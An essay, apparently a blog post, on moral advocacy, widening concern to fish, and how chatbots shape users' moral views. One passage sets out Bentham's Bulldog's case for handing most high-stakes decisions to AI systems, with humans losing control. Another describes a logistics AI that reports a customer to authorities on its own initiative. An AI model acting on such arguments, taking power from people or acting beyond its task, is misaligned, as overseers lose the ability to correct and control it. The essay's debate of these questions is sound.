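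A reader objected in the comments that people who care about animals will spend less on humans. That is true of a fixed budget, but how much humans lose depends on what people are persuaded to support. Stunning animals before slaughter prevents a great deal of suffering and costs consumers little, so persuading people to support it is close to a pure gain. Persuading them to leave whole galaxies to wild animals would take much more from humans.

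People who want to widen moral concern have two further replies, the second of which seems to me stronger. The first is that hardly anyone treasures a narrow range of concern the way they treasure their religion or family, so changing it takes little away from them.

Christiano's argument is about bargains between people who can help or hinder each other. Fish can do neither, so they will get only what the bargainers want for them.

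Christiano's side can answer that some participants already care about fish and would bargain for them. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes everything. Suppose two equally strong groups disagree about fishing, and a ban on the cruellest methods would give each of them 90 per cent of what it wants. A fight would give each an even chance of everything, which is worth 50 per cent on average. The ban is better for both, but they would bargain over it only if one group already cared about fish, which requires someone to have raised the subject.

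### Leaving the future's values to later reflection

Some AI alignment researchers go further than Christiano and think that people building powerful AI should prevent a catastrophe, then leave the future's values to a process that allows moral views to keep improving. If the Romans had been able to make their morality permanent, slavery and gladiatorial games might have lasted forever. In two thousand years, people may be as horrified by today's moral views as we are by the Romans', including the most confident views about fish.

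Waiting has a cost if somebody less patient acts first. Suppose that acting on today's best moral view has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and that fifty more years of thought would raise the chance to 85 per cent. Waiting is then better only if the chance of someone else fixing mistaken values in the meantime is below about 18 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but anyone who recommends waiting needs some estimate of that risk.)

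Critics also say that no process is neutral. Somebody has to decide who takes part, how to treat minorities and what counts as an improvement, and different decisions could lead to different values. This is a good objection to the claim that the present generation can avoid influencing future values altogether. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a procedure many groups accept would influence those values less than a conclusion one group has chosen.

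### Influence on conclusions and influence on method

The same distinction applies to chatbots. When a user asks whether fishing is wrong, a chatbot can influence the user's conclusion by answering yes or no. Or it can influence the user's method by describing the evidence on whether fish feel pain, giving the best arguments on each side, and asking what would change the user's mind.

The reader who criticised the Center on Long-Term Risk post similarly proposed that human advocates could write about the arguments for and against caring about a cause, rather than why people should care, and sincerely ask what they had missed. The post distinguishes the part of advocacy that helps people reach the view they would hold after reflection from the part that merely promotes a view, and describes only the second part as uncooperative.

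When nobody can tell which moral view is right, influencing how people reason has a clear advantage over influencing what they conclude. Promoting a conclusion does good only if the conclusion is correct, whereas better reasoning can also expose the developer's own mistakes. In a related argument on his blog *Rational Altruist*, Christiano says that if people will probably have a chance later to influence the far future predictably, then anything that makes them more capable now has a predictable effect too, even if nobody yet knows how they will use that chance.

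But a method favours some conclusions over others. A chatbot that asks for explicit reasons puts views based on tradition or revelation at a disadvantage. One that asks users to consider everyone affected has to decide whether "everyone" includes fish. Even presenting both sides implies that a question is open. The same reader did not think balance was always required, since black people in the nineteenth century did not owe anyone a balanced essay on racism.

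Researchers could measure part of the effect by randomly assigning people to assistants that encourage reflection in different ways, for example by presenting the same arguments in a different order. If people's conclusions depended on the order, the method would be steering them for no good reason. A general shift towards concern for fish would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a biased method or from people noticing something they had overlooked.

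JosephAI, the assistant for Mormons that MacAskill and Davidson imagine, shows why a developer can't avoid choosing how its AI influences users' beliefs. A version that never questions those beliefs affects what users go on believing. A version that keeps mentioning other worldviews looks fairer to a secular reader, but a believer who regards steadfast faith as a virtue may see it as repeated encouragement to doubt from a company that doesn't share the faith.

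The two versions would also have different effects over generations. If every community had a sealed-off assistant of the first kind, existing differences might persist because nobody heard them challenged. Communities might slowly become more alike if they all had the second kind and every assistant mentioned the same alternatives. A reasonable middle course would be to answer honestly about other worldviews when asked, never encourage users to cut off their friends, and otherwise leave the subject alone, though this would still favour people who think to ask.

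### What developers tell their models to do

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat contested moral questions much as a civil servant or mediator might, giving balanced information and generally not volunteering opinions on divisive issues such as abortion. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

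Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. Its test for manipulation is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution notes that because copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models to take an objective point of view by default and never to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda. Steering can include manipulation, omitting or selectively emphasising certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

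Both companies therefore restrict influence on conclusions much more than influence on method. Neither set of rules settles the fish-farm case, because a model can't apply the rule about balance until it has decided whether concern for the fish's suffering is a viewpoint that a fair answer has to include.

### AI that does more than answer

Some proposals would give AI a more active moral role. MacAskill and Davidson describe an AI that manages a company's logistics and notices that a customer is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers. An AI trained only to do its job ignores the pattern, while one trained to be a good citizen alerts the authorities. As advisers, AI systems could look for solutions that benefit everyone, prefer options that are good for society as well as the user, and object to reckless plans. In these examples, humans keep control of most decisions.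 MacAskill and Davidson claim that the choice between an ethical AI and an obedient one matters a great deal, not that the ethical one is always better.

Bentham's Bulldog would eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The argument is that such systems could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid change. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that a world with no moral direction would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value. On this view, human control would probably lead to a world with no moral direction.

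The proposal allows a handover only if people have strong evidence that the systems aren't hiding bad motives, and the systems have shown coherent preferences, skill in philosophy and a willingness to revise their values. The systems would also need a record of good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that humans would lose their say by arguing that far more digital minds than humans may one day exist, and that refusing them political rights would exclude more beings, and more seriously.

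Both proposals allow for compromise, but between different parties. MacAskill and Davidson's "compromise alignment" would keep AI within limits agreed in advance by a coalition of powerful groups. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act like a parliament of moral theories, with each theory given seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. The first proposal is easier to carry out because the coalition exists and can say what it wants. The second might treat fish better, but somebody would have to estimate what people would believe after a kind of reflection that nobody has done.

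Present opinion would still matter to a handover of power to AI, because people would first have to agree to it and judge which systems were wise. Most American voters currently want AI to remain a tool. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but those philosophers would judge by present standards, which chatbots may already have influenced. An AI that persuaded people to hand power to AI would also be arguing for its own advancement, which is a reason to rely more on its record than on its arguments.

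### Reticence and silence

The case for chatbots being reticent about their moral views is largely about scale. A chatbot's bad moral advice reaches everyone who asks for it, far more people than a priest's congregation, and the few people who can correct the chatbot are unelected. Users who suspect a chatbot of promoting a cause may also stop trusting it on matters of fact, including facts that would have changed their minds.

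However, silence influences people too. When GPT-4 left the fish out of its answers about the poisoned fish farm, a user who had never thought about fish would have come away with the impression that only the neighbour's loss mattered. Repeated across millions of conversations, such omissions help to keep opinion as it is, which is good only if present opinion is right. A company whose AI stays silent on moral questions also leaves persuasion to less scrupulous companies.

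Mentioning a consideration is a much smaller intervention than saying how much it should count. A chatbot can note that the poison would also make the fish suffer and leave the user to decide whether that matters. But it can't mention everything, or an answer about the fish farm would also cover the insects on the bank. One workable rule is to include whatever users would be glad to have learned, judged by their own values. A company could test this by adding the sentence about fish to a random sample of answers and later asking readers whether it belonged.
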